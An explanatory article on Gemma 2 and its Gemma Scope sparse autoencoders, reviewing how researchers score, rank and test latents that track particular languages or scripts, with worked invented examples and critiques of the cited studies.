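# Language-Specific and Cross-Lingual Features in Gemma 2's Sparse Autoencoders

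## Gemma 2, Gemma Scope and the ideas the rest depends on

Gemma 2 is a family of language models that Google DeepMind released in 2024, in sizes of roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, with weights that anyone can download. Gemma Scope, released the same year, is a set of sparse autoencoders for these models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a long vector of numbers from inside a model and rewrites it as a sum of a few components, some of which a person can recognise and name. Some components in Gemma 2 are active mainly on text in one language, some are active across many languages, and others are associated with harmful requests or refusals. Researchers study them to learn how a model separates a sentence's meaning from its language, and whether safety training in English carries over to other languages.

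### The residual stream

Gemma 2 handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Cross-entropy loss measures how good those predictions are. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero. Researchers also use this measure to study a finished model, by disturbing something inside it and seeing how much the loss rises and on which text. Languages break into tokens differently, so raw losses on Thai and French text are not on the same scale. The change in loss on a given text is a safer measure of the disturbance's effect.

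Between the input and the prediction stands a stack of layers: 26 in the 2B model, 42 in the 9B and 46 in the 27B, according to the Gemma Team's *Gemma 2* (2024). At every token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream, which is 2,304 numbers long in the 2B model and 3,584 in the 9B. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. Neither part overwrites the residual stream. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so after three layers the vector is

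h₃ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + a₃ + m₃

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and a and m are the attention and MLP outputs.

This way of looking at the model goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It implies that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a change at layer 10 can affect everything downstream. It also implies that the individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect the 1,500th number in the vector to stand for French.

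### Why single neurons mix several meanings

A single neuron inside an MLP can respond to several unrelated kinds of text, even though neurons look more promising because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who tested it only on Korean and French sentences might have called it a Korean neuron, and then been surprised when switching it off damaged the model's handling of citations.

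The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks trained on synthetic data can represent more features than they have dimensions when each feature is rarely present. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere little if only a few are in use at once. As a result, each neuron takes part in representing many features.

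For large language models this remains a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Neurons can also mix meanings for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each followed by a different token. If the neuron marks one situation and lumps the rest together, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it marks two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training on cross-entropy loss therefore favours the mixed neuron, even without superposition. Whichever explanation is right, it is better to look for directions in the space than to rely on single neurons.

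### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of such directions, its dictionary, for one place in the model. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call each unit a latent, to avoid confusing what the autoencoder has learned with whatever features the model may really have. Many other papers say "feature" for both. Given an activation x, the encoder works out how strongly each latent is active, and the decoder rebuilds x from those strengths:

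f(x) = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The W's are learned matrices and the b's are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent contributes when it is active. JumpReLU leaves a number z unchanged if z is above a threshold θ and sets it to zero otherwise. Each latent has its own learned θ.

An invented example with three dimensions and four latents shows the steps. Let the activation be x = (3.4, 3.7, 2.0), let every threshold be 1, and set the offsets to zero. For simplicity, the encoder takes the dot product of x with each decoder direction. Lieberum and colleagues initialized their encoders the same way before training them.

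| Latent | Decoder direction | Before the threshold | After the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.62 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.4 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). The squared error is 0.25, and two latents account for the activation. If A were usually active on French text and B on text about weather, we could read the vector as "French, about weather", plus a remainder the dictionary misses.

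The threshold removes latent C without shrinking A and B. A plain ReLU, which zeroes only negative numbers, would keep C at 0.62, leaving three latents active and raising the squared error to 0.86. Lowering all the encoder's offsets by 1 would set C to zero, but it would also shrink A to 4 and B to 1, for an error of 2.25. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU autoencoder to avoid both problems. On Gemma 2 9B, at equal sparsity, its reconstructions were consistently more accurate than those of Gated autoencoders and at least as accurate as those of TopK autoencoders. Human raters found the latents of all three about equally interpretable.

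Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the number of active latents. The average number active per token is the dictionary's L0. Raising λ lowers L0, which shortens the description but worsens the reconstruction.

A dictionary is one of several workable decompositions of a model's activations. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an autoencoder on the same data from a different random start often recovers fewer than half of the latents, although frequent and clear ones tend to be stable. Latents for widely used languages are probably among the stable ones, but confirming this would require retraining the dictionaries. A latent's number identifies it only within its own dictionary.

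### What Gemma Scope contains

The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents likely overlap. Counting versions at different sparsity levels, there are more than 2,000 autoencoders. Lieberum and colleagues covered three places in each layer of the 2B and 9B base models: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. The language work relies mostly on the residual stream. The residual stream dictionaries are listed below, with layers numbered from zero, so layer 20 is the twenty-first.

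| Model | At every layer | At selected layers only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2B base | 16K and 65K latents | 32K, 131K, 262K and 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| 9B base | 16K and 131K | 32K, 65K, 262K and 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| 27B base | none | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| 9B instruction-tuned | none | 16K and 131K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model is trained further to answer requests and to decline some of them. Dictionaries made from an instruction-tuned model exist only for the residual stream at three layers of the 9B. The only dictionaries for the other 39 layers of the 9B, and for the 2B and 27B, were made from base models, so much of the safety work has to apply base-model dictionaries to instruction-tuned models.

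The 16K dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, the 1M dictionaries on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. Even the narrowest has about seven latents for every dimension of the 2B model's residual stream. Wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better at a given L0, but they also tend to split a general latent into specialised ones. For example, a single latent for French might be replaced by separate latents for French legal prose and French conversation, and a researcher searching for "the French latent" would then find only part of what they were looking for.

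For each layer and width, Gemma Scope offers several dictionaries with different L0s, trained with different values of λ, and papers differ in which they use. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses the one with the second-smallest L0 at each layer. To help with the choice, Lieberum and colleagues report how much the model's cross-entropy loss rises when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the real activation. The rise is larger for the residual stream than for attention or MLP outputs. They suspect this is because later layers receive everything from earlier ones through the residual stream, so even small errors there do damage.

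### Which languages went into the dictionaries and the models

To train the base-model dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues ran Gemma 2 on text from the same distribution as the first Gemma's pretraining data. Google's *Model Page* for that model puts the data at 6 trillion tokens and describes its web documents as primarily English. For the instruction-tuned dictionaries, Lieberum and colleagues used the same documents but placed the marker that opens a user's turn before each one and the marker that opens the model's reply after it, so these dictionaries weren't trained on actual conversations.

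There is some sign that the English-heavy training text affected the dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues compared the rise in loss across parts of the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and found that the dictionaries did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual set of European Parliament proceedings. They conjecture that the Europarl result arose because the training text was mostly English. That is plausible, and it could also matter for steering, but the comparison can't establish it because Europarl also differs from the other parts in genre. Comparing the English speeches in Europarl with their translations would be a better test. Deng and colleagues list the lack of curated multilingual training data among the limitations of their own study.

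Google has said little about Gemma 2 itself. *Gemma 2* reports that the 27B model was pretrained on 13 trillion tokens, the 9B on 8 trillion and the 2B on 2 trillion. It describes the data as "primarily-English" but gives no breakdown by language, and it says the models were not trained specifically for state-of-the-art multilingual ability. Google's *Model Page* for Gemma 2 describes the output as English-language text. Yet the models share a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens with Google's larger Gemini models, and Google designed that vocabulary for many languages.

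One outside estimate comes from *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), which infers the mix of text behind a tokenizer from the order in which it merges characters into longer tokens. That order depends on how common each combination was in the text. The paper estimates 45.7% English and 28.4% non-English text for the first Gemma, with the non-English part leaning more towards Latin and Cyrillic scripts than in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Gemma 2 uses the same tokenizer, but that tokenizer is a subset of Gemini's. The text that shaped it need not resemble the text Google later trained Gemma 2 on, so the percentages are weak evidence about Gemma 2's own data.

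The languages of the training data are much better documented for the stage after pretraining. The Gemma Team used English-only prompts and responses for instruction tuning, and English-only preference data for the reward model that guided reinforcement learning. So if Gemma 2 refuses a harmful request in Korean, it did not learn to do so from Korean examples at this stage.

### Parallel text, and three questions to keep apart

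If a latent is more active on a Korean news site than on an English cookery blog, the cause could be the language, the topic or the style. Parallel text, which gives the same sentences in several languages, removes most of the doubt by keeping the meaning fixed. The commonly used collection is FLORES-200, which consists of English sentences and their translations into 200 languages. Deng and colleagues use ten of these: English, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Vietnamese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Arabic. The control is imperfect because translating from English into Thai, for example, also changes the script, the word order and the number of tokens, and a latent could be responding to any of those.

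Parallel text directly shows only when a latent is active. Finding out what the latent causes requires intervening on it, by removing or adding to its contribution and observing the output. Bricken and colleagues point out that an autoencoder trains on activations alone, with no information about how they affect the model's output, so those effects are a real check on an interpretation. Barez and colleagues divide this check into necessity (does the behaviour disappear when the latent does?), sufficiency (does activating the latent alone produce the behaviour?) and specificity (does the effect match the supposed concept and nothing else?).

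Work across languages also has to test whether a latent has the same effect in each language. For example, a latent might be equally active on dangerous requests in English and in Thai. Removing it might stop the model from refusing in English but change nothing in Thai, either because other latents produce the refusal there or because the model wasn't refusing in the first place. Activations alone would not reveal this difference, so researchers have to repeat the intervention in each language.

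## Ranking latents by how closely they follow one language

Researchers have to find a French latent before they can intervene on it. Even the narrowest residual stream dictionaries for the 2B model together hold about 426,000 latents across its 26 layers, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers score every latent for each language and inspect only the highest-scoring ones. Several scores are in use, and they can rank different latents first for French.

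The procedure is broadly similar whichever score they choose:

1. Choose texts in several languages, ideally translations of the same sentences.
2. Run the model on each text and record the vector at every token position after a given layer.
3. Encode each vector with that layer's sparse autoencoder. This gives every latent an activation at every token, and most of these are zero.
4. For each latent, average the activations over the tokens of each language, counting the zeros.
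5. Turn the averages into a score.
6. Sort the latents by score, separately for each language and layer, and keep the top few.

A latent's mean activation includes the tokens where it is zero, so it depends on both how often the latent is active and how strongly. A latent with an activation of 20 on half the French tokens and 0 on the rest has the same mean, 10, as one with an activation of 10 on all of them. Much of the disagreement between scores comes from how they treat frequency and strength.

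### The monolinguality score

Deng and colleagues use a simple difference, the monolinguality score ν. For a latent s, a language L and K languages in all:

μ(s, L) = mean activation of s over all the tokens in L

γ(s, L) = [sum of μ(s, I) over every language I except L] / (K − 1)

ν(s, L) = μ(s, L) − γ(s, L)

Every comparison language has the same weight in γ, even if it breaks the same sentences into more tokens.

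Here is an invented example with three languages and four latents. Each cell under a language gives the latent's mean activation, followed in brackets by the share of tokens on which the latent is active.

| Latent | English | French | Spanish | ν for French | ν for Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French only | 0 (0%) | 10 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| French and Spanish | 0 (0%) | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | 12 − 5 = 7 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
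| Faint French only | 0 (0%) | 3 (60%) | 0 (0%) | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 |
| Every language | 16 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 18 (100%) | 20 − 17 = 3 | 18 − 18 = 0 |

The French-only latent ranks first for French, as it should. But the latent active in both French and Spanish ranks second, well ahead of the faint latent that responds only to French, and it also ranks first for Spanish. The faint latent only ties with the one that is active on every token of every language, because ν measures the gap between languages without scaling it by the size of the activations.

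Adding languages can make this worse. If we add seven that don't activate the French-and-Spanish latent, we divide its Spanish mean by nine instead of two. Its ν for French then rises from 7 to 10.9, overtaking the French-only latent. In general, a latent that is equally active in two of K languages keeps (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the score it would have if it were active in just one, which is 1/2 with three languages and 8/9 with ten. A high ν therefore shows that a latent separates a language from most of the comparison set, but only the individual means show whether it also separates the language from a close relative.

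Deng and colleagues calculated ν for latents in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using the first 100 FLORES items in each of their ten languages. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the four highest-ranked latents for each language had a much higher ν than a random latent, whose value was too small to see on their chart. In most languages the top latent also had a much higher ν than the next three, though some languages had a second latent with a high ν. The pattern was similar in all three models at four depths, from the first layer to the last. For example, latent 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has a high mean activation on Chinese and a very low one on the other nine languages.

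The comparison with a random latent is weak evidence, since the best of many thousands will beat a typical one on almost any score. The steep drop in score after the top latent is more convincing, because we would expect the top few scores to be close together if the ranking mostly reflected noise from a sample of 100 sentences. But the drop depends on the dictionary as well as the model, since a wider dictionary that splits French among several latents might give several middling scores instead of a single high one.

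After this stage, Deng and colleagues left English out of their experiments because it is the primary language of most large language models and often behaves differently from other languages. The results from other scores, discussed below, support this.

### Comparing each language with English alone

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, use English as the only comparison language. They wanted to turn English output into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French, so the contrast with English was the one that mattered to them. They calculated it in two ways:

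Δ = average activation in target-language sentences − average activation in English sentences

Δ_final = average activation at the last token of target-language sentences − the same for English

For Δ they averaged over the tokens within each sentence and then over sentences, so a short sentence counts as much as a long one. (Deng and colleagues pool all the tokens, which gives long sentences more weight.) They used 1,000 sentence pairs per language from Tatoeba, a collection of short sentences translated by volunteers. They scored every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with dictionaries of 16,384 latents, and kept the three latents with the largest differences.

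This score compares each language only with English. In the invented example, the French-and-Spanish latent now ranks first for French, with a score of 12 against 10 for the French-only latent. A latent active on every language except English could rank first in all four lists.

There is some evidence that the ranking did not pick general "not English" latents at layer 29 of the 9B. Chou and colleagues used 50 sentences per language to measure how much each attention head, one of the parallel units inside attention, adds along the direction of each language's chosen latent. Head 12 contributed by far the most when the input was in the latent's own language, but did not stand out when the input was in one of the other three. A general "not English" latent should not show that pattern. However, the sample is small and covers only one layer, and reporting each latent's mean activation in all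 five languages would have been a more direct check.

The last-token version uses only one activation per sentence, so it is noisier, but by that token the model has processed the whole sentence. Latents chosen this way gave better steering results across all layers. A possible drawback is that the last token is usually a punctuation mark. Chinese and Japanese have their own full stop, so a latent for that mark could score high on Δ_final while having little to do with either language.

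### Counting how often a latent is active

Both differences depend on activation strength. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, discard it and count only how often a latent is active. They adapted their method, SAE-LAPE, from an earlier one for finding language-specific neurons. LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. For l languages:

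p(k) = share of tokens in language k on which the latent is active

q(k) = p(k) / [p(1) + … + p(l)]

LAPE = −[sum of q(k) ln q(k) over all l languages]

The entropy is zero for a latent that is active in only one language and reaches its maximum, ln l, for one that is equally common in all l languages. In the invented example, both French-only latents score 0, the French-and-Spanish latent scores 0.69 and the every-language latent scores 1.10. The faint French latent, which ranked far below the strong one by ν, ties with it by entropy.

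Entropy alone would also give a perfect score to a latent that was active on a single French token in the whole corpus. Andrylie and colleagues therefore keep only latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in at least one language. They then assign each latent to every language where its p is at least half its highest p, and call it language-specific if only one language qualifies. The French-and-Spanish latent fails this test because its p in Spanish (50%) is more than half its p in French (60%).

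The rule is loose enough to pass latents with nearly maximal entropy. With fifteen languages, a latent could be 49% as common in each of the other fourteen as in its top language and still pass, with an entropy of 2.68 out of a possible 2.71. In practice, most latents that passed had low entropy.

Andrylie and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.2 1B, where 540 of about two million latents qualified as language-specific. They repeated part of the work on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In both model families, the language-specific latents were mostly in the middle and late layers. Deng and colleagues also found language-specific latents in Gemma 2, but they used dictionaries for the residual stream, whereas Andrylie and colleagues used dictionaries for MLP outputs. Neither study's results can therefore confirm the individual latents found in the other.

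Because SAE-LAPE ignores activation strength, its labels can miss a language in which a latent is strongly active. In Llama 3.2 1B, a latent it assigned to Turkish was most strongly active on verb endings in Romance languages, and one it assigned to Japanese was strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. Both latents were active often in the assigned language but strongly in another.

The frequency filter also removes anything rare, such as a latent for one French verb ending, and it seems to affect some languages more than others. The Llama dictionaries were trained on text in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and each of these had fewer language-specific latents than the ten other languages. German had 13 and Russian had 26. Andrylie and colleagues link this to how often each language appears in the dictionary's training text. A dictionary trained on a lot of text in a language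 may learn finer distinctions within it, as they suggest for English, so fewer of its latents would be common enough to pass the filter. The number of latents is a poor measure of how well the model handles a language.

### Measuring how well a latent identifies a language

Another approach is to ask how much a latent's activation tells us about whether a text is in a given language. Mutual information measures this as the reduction in uncertainty about the language once we know the activation. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, calculate it for one language against all the rest. If y is 1 for texts in the chosen language and 0 for all others:

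MI(s, y) = sum of p(s, y) ln [p(s, y) / (p(s) p(y))] over the values of s and y

score = MI(s, y) × sign of (mean of s when y is 1 − mean of s when y is 0)

The sign is there because a latent that is inactive only in French identifies French just as well as one that is active only in French.

Suppose we record only whether each latent in the invented example is on or off, and give each language the same number of tokens. The scores for French are then 0.28 for the faint French latent, 0.22 for the strong one, 0.06 for the French-and-Spanish latent and 0 for the one that is always on. The faint latent scores higher than the strong one because it is active on 60% of French tokens, compared with only 50% for the strong one.

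Mutual information penalises a latent for being shared between languages much more heavily than ν does. With eight languages, a latent that is always on in one and always off in the other seven has a mutual information of 0.38. If it is also always on in a second language, that falls by nearly half, to 0.20, while its ν falls by only a seventh.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar, however, use the activation values themselves, so a latent that is active on every language can still score well if its values differ between languages. Suppose the every-language latent had an activation of exactly 20 on every French token, 18 on every Spanish one and 16 on every English one. It would identify French perfectly and get the maximum score, 0.64. Their formula for encoding also leaves out the step that sets small or negative values to zero. If their code does the same, a latent could score well because of differences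 among values below its threshold, even though it would never be active in the usual sense.

They tested three instruction-tuned models on prompts in English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. The models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. The prompts came from TechHazardQA, a set of 7,745 potentially harmful or unethical questions about technology, which they translated from English into the other languages. They took the activation at the last token of each prompt and kept the top five latents per language at each layer to compare with latents linked to harmful and safe answers.

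Their choice of position has an advantage over the last token of a plain sentence. A chat template normally ends every prompt with the same markers, so the last token is identical in all eight languages, and any difference between languages there must come from earlier in the prompt. However, always keeping five latents may be too many. If one latent scores far above the others, as Deng and colleagues found with ν in most languages, the other four could be only loosely connected to the language.

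### Finding latents without a second language

All these scores need text in at least two languages. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) replace the comparison languages with sequences of random tokens, which contain no coherent language. They noticed that many of the latents most active on text in a given language respond to things like punctuation and spacing, which occur in every language, and reasoned that such latents should also be active on random tokens.

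For each sentence in the target language, they draw a sequence of similar length at random from the model's vocabulary. Then they calculate two frequencies for each latent:

ρ_lang = share of target-language sentences in which the latent is active on at least one token

ρ_rand = share of random sequences in which it is active on at least one token

A latent is language-specific if ρ_lang is at least τ and ρ_rand is below τ, where τ is a cutoff between 0 and 1. These latents are then ranked by their mean activation on the target language.

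Most of the analysis used τ = 1, so a latent had to be active somewhere in every target-language sentence. On Llama 3.1 8B, filtering with random tokens removed nearly all of the candidates and typically left fewer than five per language. The results stabilized at about 100 sentences. Steering failed almost completely without the filter, so its success depends mostly on removing general latents.

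The filter can remove too few latents or too many. With τ at 1, it keeps even a latent that is active in 99 of 100 random sequences. If τ is lower, random sequences might activate a genuine language latent often enough for the filter to remove it, because the vocabulary contains pieces of real words in many languages. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that filtering with random tokens may sometimes remove too much.

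A bigger concern is that the method never compares French with Spanish. The French-and-Spanish latent in the invented example would probably pass the filter and rank first for French, with a mean of 12 against 10. Wong and colleagues checked their top latents on English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, and each was strongly active only on its own language. But Portuguese was the only Romance language in the set, so a latent for Romance languages in general would have looked specific to Portuguese.

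The LangFIR paper also tried replacing the random tokens with text in the other eleven languages of its steering experiment. This improved steering only slightly, so random tokens are nearly as good for that purpose. The paper tested LangFIR on Gemma 3 1B and 4B and on Llama 3.1 8B, but not on Gemma 2. The method could also be used with Gemma Scope, and it would be most helpful for languages with little parallel text.

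### Why English is hard to rank

Several of these methods work less well for English. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wong and colleagues consistently found fewer latents for English than for other languages, and the top English latent had a mean activation near zero. In both Gemma 2 models, Andrylie and colleagues found fewer language-specific latents for English than for any of the other fourteen languages.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the lack of a clear English latent comes from the model. If the model represents general concepts in a form close to English, little may mark English alone. Andrylie and colleagues also point to the dictionaries, which were trained mostly on English text and may therefore have split English among many narrow latents. Training a dictionary for Gemma 2 on equal amounts of text in each language should produce a clear English latent if the dictionaries are the cause, and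 should change little if the model is.

Scores based on differences can also make a latent look specific to English when it isn't. Wong and colleagues found that latents with no particular language were active on all five of the languages they studied, but noticeably more so on English, which can give them a fairly high ν for English.

### Choices that change the ranking

Parallel sentences keep the topic the same across languages, but they don't make the sample representative. A latent that follows French in short Tatoeba sentences might not rank highest for French on FLORES passages or questions about dangerous technology. Andrylie and colleagues combined three datasets and had between 1,000 and 3,000 examples per language, so the text did not fully match across languages. A latent that responds to a topic could therefore more easily be mistaken for one that responds to a language.

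The ranking depends on how many comparison languages there are and how closely they are related. Three of the ten languages in Deng and colleagues' set are Romance languages, and at several layers of Gemma 2 2B one latent is among the top two for both French and Spanish. Upadhyaya and Sikdar's eight include no Romance language, so adding French alone would not reveal that kind of overlap. A simple safeguard is to subtract the highest of the other languages' means instead of their average. In the invented example, this gives the French-only latent 10, the faint French one 3, and the other two 2 each, which puts both French-only latents ahead of the shared ones.

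Averaging activation over all tokens favours latents that stay active throughout a text. Using only the last token favours latents that are active once the model has read the whole text, and these may be more relevant to what it writes next. The two methods may therefore rank different latents first.

Wong and colleagues found that language-specific latents in Llama 3.1 8B were much more strongly active in late layers than in early ones. If Gemma 2 behaves the same way, a higher ν at layer 20 than at layer 5 could simply reflect larger activations. Dividing ν by the sum of μ and γ would put latents on a common scale from −1 to 1, but it would also give a score of 1 to a latent that was active on one French token and nowhere else. The normalized score would therefore need a minimum activation frequency, as SAE-LAPE has. Raw size is still useful because a strongly active latent usually contributes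 more to the reconstruction, so removing it may have a larger effect.

With a lower L0, a language's weaker second latent might drop out of the ranking entirely, while a higher L0 could push more latents over SAE-LAPE's 10% threshold. Deng and colleagues used the second-smallest L0 throughout and did not report rankings at any other, so the size of this effect on ν is unknown. Measuring it would take little more than repeating the ranking with the neighbouring dictionaries at the same layer and matching latents by decoder direction.

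## Checking whether a language latent follows words, script or context

A high rank does not show what a latent responds to. The top Korean latent could respond to Korean words, to the Hangul alphabet, or to any token in a Korean sentence. These nearly always occur together in ordinary Korean text, so a latent that responds to any one of them would score well.

Of the ten languages that Deng and colleagues compared, English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Vietnamese share the Latin alphabet, so a latent that clearly separates Spanish from the other four must respond to something besides script. Korean, Thai, Arabic, Chinese and Japanese each have their own script, although Japanese shares some characters with Chinese. A latent that picks out one of these five may only be following its script, and the only way to find out is to change the script, the words or the surrounding sentence while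 keeping the other two fixed.

### Changing the sentence around a word

Deng and colleagues tested the effect of context using code-switching, which means mixing languages within a text. They had GPT-4o write five simple sentences in each language, all ending in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages to make eight variants of each sentence. For example, an English sentence about a museum visit ends in "gallery", which one variant replaces with the Spanish "galería". They measured how active each language's latents were on the final noun, with and without the rest of the sentence before it.

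In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish latent was barely active on French or Korean nouns on their own. After a Spanish sentence, it was more active on both, though still less than on a Spanish noun in the same position. The French latent was also less active on French nouns after a Spanish sentence than on the same nouns alone, and the Korean latent was less active on Korean nouns. All these changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean.

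Deng and colleagues conclude that the Spanish context leads the model to process the foreign noun as if it were Spanish. Alternatively, the latent may follow the language of the next word. The model uses the vector at the noun to predict that word, which will probably be Spanish after a Spanish sentence. This would also help explain why the effect grows with depth.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers sparse autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen models, provides some evidence for this second reading. When a model unexpectedly switches to Chinese, the Chinese latent's pre-threshold value rises before the first Chinese token, so the script of the current token can't be causing the rise.

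Five sentences are enough to show the direction of a large effect, but not much more. If the prefix had no effect and each noun were equally likely to go up or down, all five would go up one time in 32. The same pattern at many layers adds little evidence, because every layer processes the same five sentences. It is more persuasive that Deng and colleagues found similar results with Japanese and Thai prefixes, and in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

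The reason for the difference between French and Korean is much less certain. Deng and colleagues suggest that it may be the similarity of French to Spanish, but the two languages also share an alphabet, and many French nouns look almost the same as their Spanish equivalents. Testing Vietnamese nouns would help, because Vietnamese uses Latin letters but is unrelated to Spanish. If they gave the same result as the Korean nouns, the alphabet would be an unlikely explanation.

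A noun on its own is also a poor baseline, because adding a Spanish sentence before it both gives it a context and moves it away from the start of the text. Either change could affect the noun's activations, whatever language the sentence is in. A better test would compare the same French noun after Spanish, French and Thai versions of one sentence.

### Changing the script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, changed the script of sentences while keeping the words. They used a standard transliteration tool to convert FLORES sentences in Hindi, Urdu, Russian, Chinese, Korean and other languages into Latin letters, once with diacritics and, where this made a difference, once without. They then used SAE-LAPE on dictionaries for MLP outputs to select language-associated latents separately for each version, and compared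 the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity between the native-script and romanised lists was typically below 0.3. The similarity between the romanised lists and the English list was close to zero, so romanised Hindi did not simply activate the English latents. Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern, with somewhat more overlap in the middle layers, and the separation persisted in Gemma 2 9B.

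Verma and colleagues call the lists nearly disjoint, which is too strong for the upper end of this range. Two lists of 100 latents with 46 in common have a similarity of 46/154, or 0.30, so a score just under 0.3 can mean that nearly half the latents in each list stay the same when the script changes. At 0.11, their approximate score for Llama 3.2 1B, about a fifth stay the same.

SAE-LAPE's 10% frequency cutoff may also exaggerate the change. A latent that is active on 12% of tokens in native-script Hindi and 9% in romanised Hindi would be missing from the romanised list, even though its behaviour has hardly changed.

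A more serious worry is that the models may not understand the romanised text. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate the text into English and scoring the translations by their similarity to a reference.

| Language | Gemma 2 2B, native script | Gemma 2 2B, romanised | Gemma 2 9B, native script | Gemma 2 9B, romanised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
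| Hindi | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Korean | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

They argue that the larger models' scores rule out poor understanding as the explanation. This is convincing for Russian in the 9B model, but much less so for Korean in the 9B or for most of these languages in the 2B. If Gemma 2 2B processes romanised Korean very poorly, its Korean latents might stay inactive because the model hasn't recognised the language.

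Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words in each sentence, which had much less effect than changing the script. In Gemma 2 2B, the lists of qualifying latents from normal and shuffled text overlapped heavily, although some languages had too few latents for a stable comparison. The shuffling result shows only that the latents don't depend much on word order, so it is weak support for the paper's conclusion that language-associated units mainly encode surface form. The words in a shuffled Hindi sentence are still Hindi, with Hindi endings and other Hindi words around them, so a latent that followed vocabulary or context would stay on the list as easily as one that followed the script.

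A minority of latents stay on the list in both scripts. In Gemma 2 2B, their activations predicted a language's family, syntax and sound system better than the activations of latents that were on the list in only one script. A search for latents that represent Hindi as a language, regardless of script, could start with this minority.

### Serbian, which has two alphabets

Serbian gives a cleaner test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and a fixed mapping converts one to the other. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, objects that the romanised text in Verma and colleagues' experiment is largely synthetic, so romanising changes how natural the text is as well as its script. Karne used 300 FLORES sentences with Gemma 3 27B and Gemma Scope 2, the successors to Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, and compared all the latents active at the last token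 of each version. The last column below shows the approximate share of latents in common, calculated from the mean similarity by assuming that both sets are the same size.

| What differs between the two texts | Mean Jaccard similarity | Share in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Script only (Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin) | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording only (English and an English paraphrase) | 0.63 | 77% |
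| Language, with the same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording (English and a Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 | 56% |
| Everything, including meaning (unrelated English and Russian) | 0.13 | 23% |

Karne found that changing the script made less difference than rewording the sentence. Verma and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but they counted only latents associated with a language. Karne counted every active latent, so the language latents could change completely and barely affect the similarity. Suppose 20 latents are active on each version of a sentence, roughly the number Karne found at a middle layer, and 18 of them respond to its content. If the other two mark the language and are both replaced when the script changes, the two versions still share 18 of 22 latents, a similarity of 0.82.

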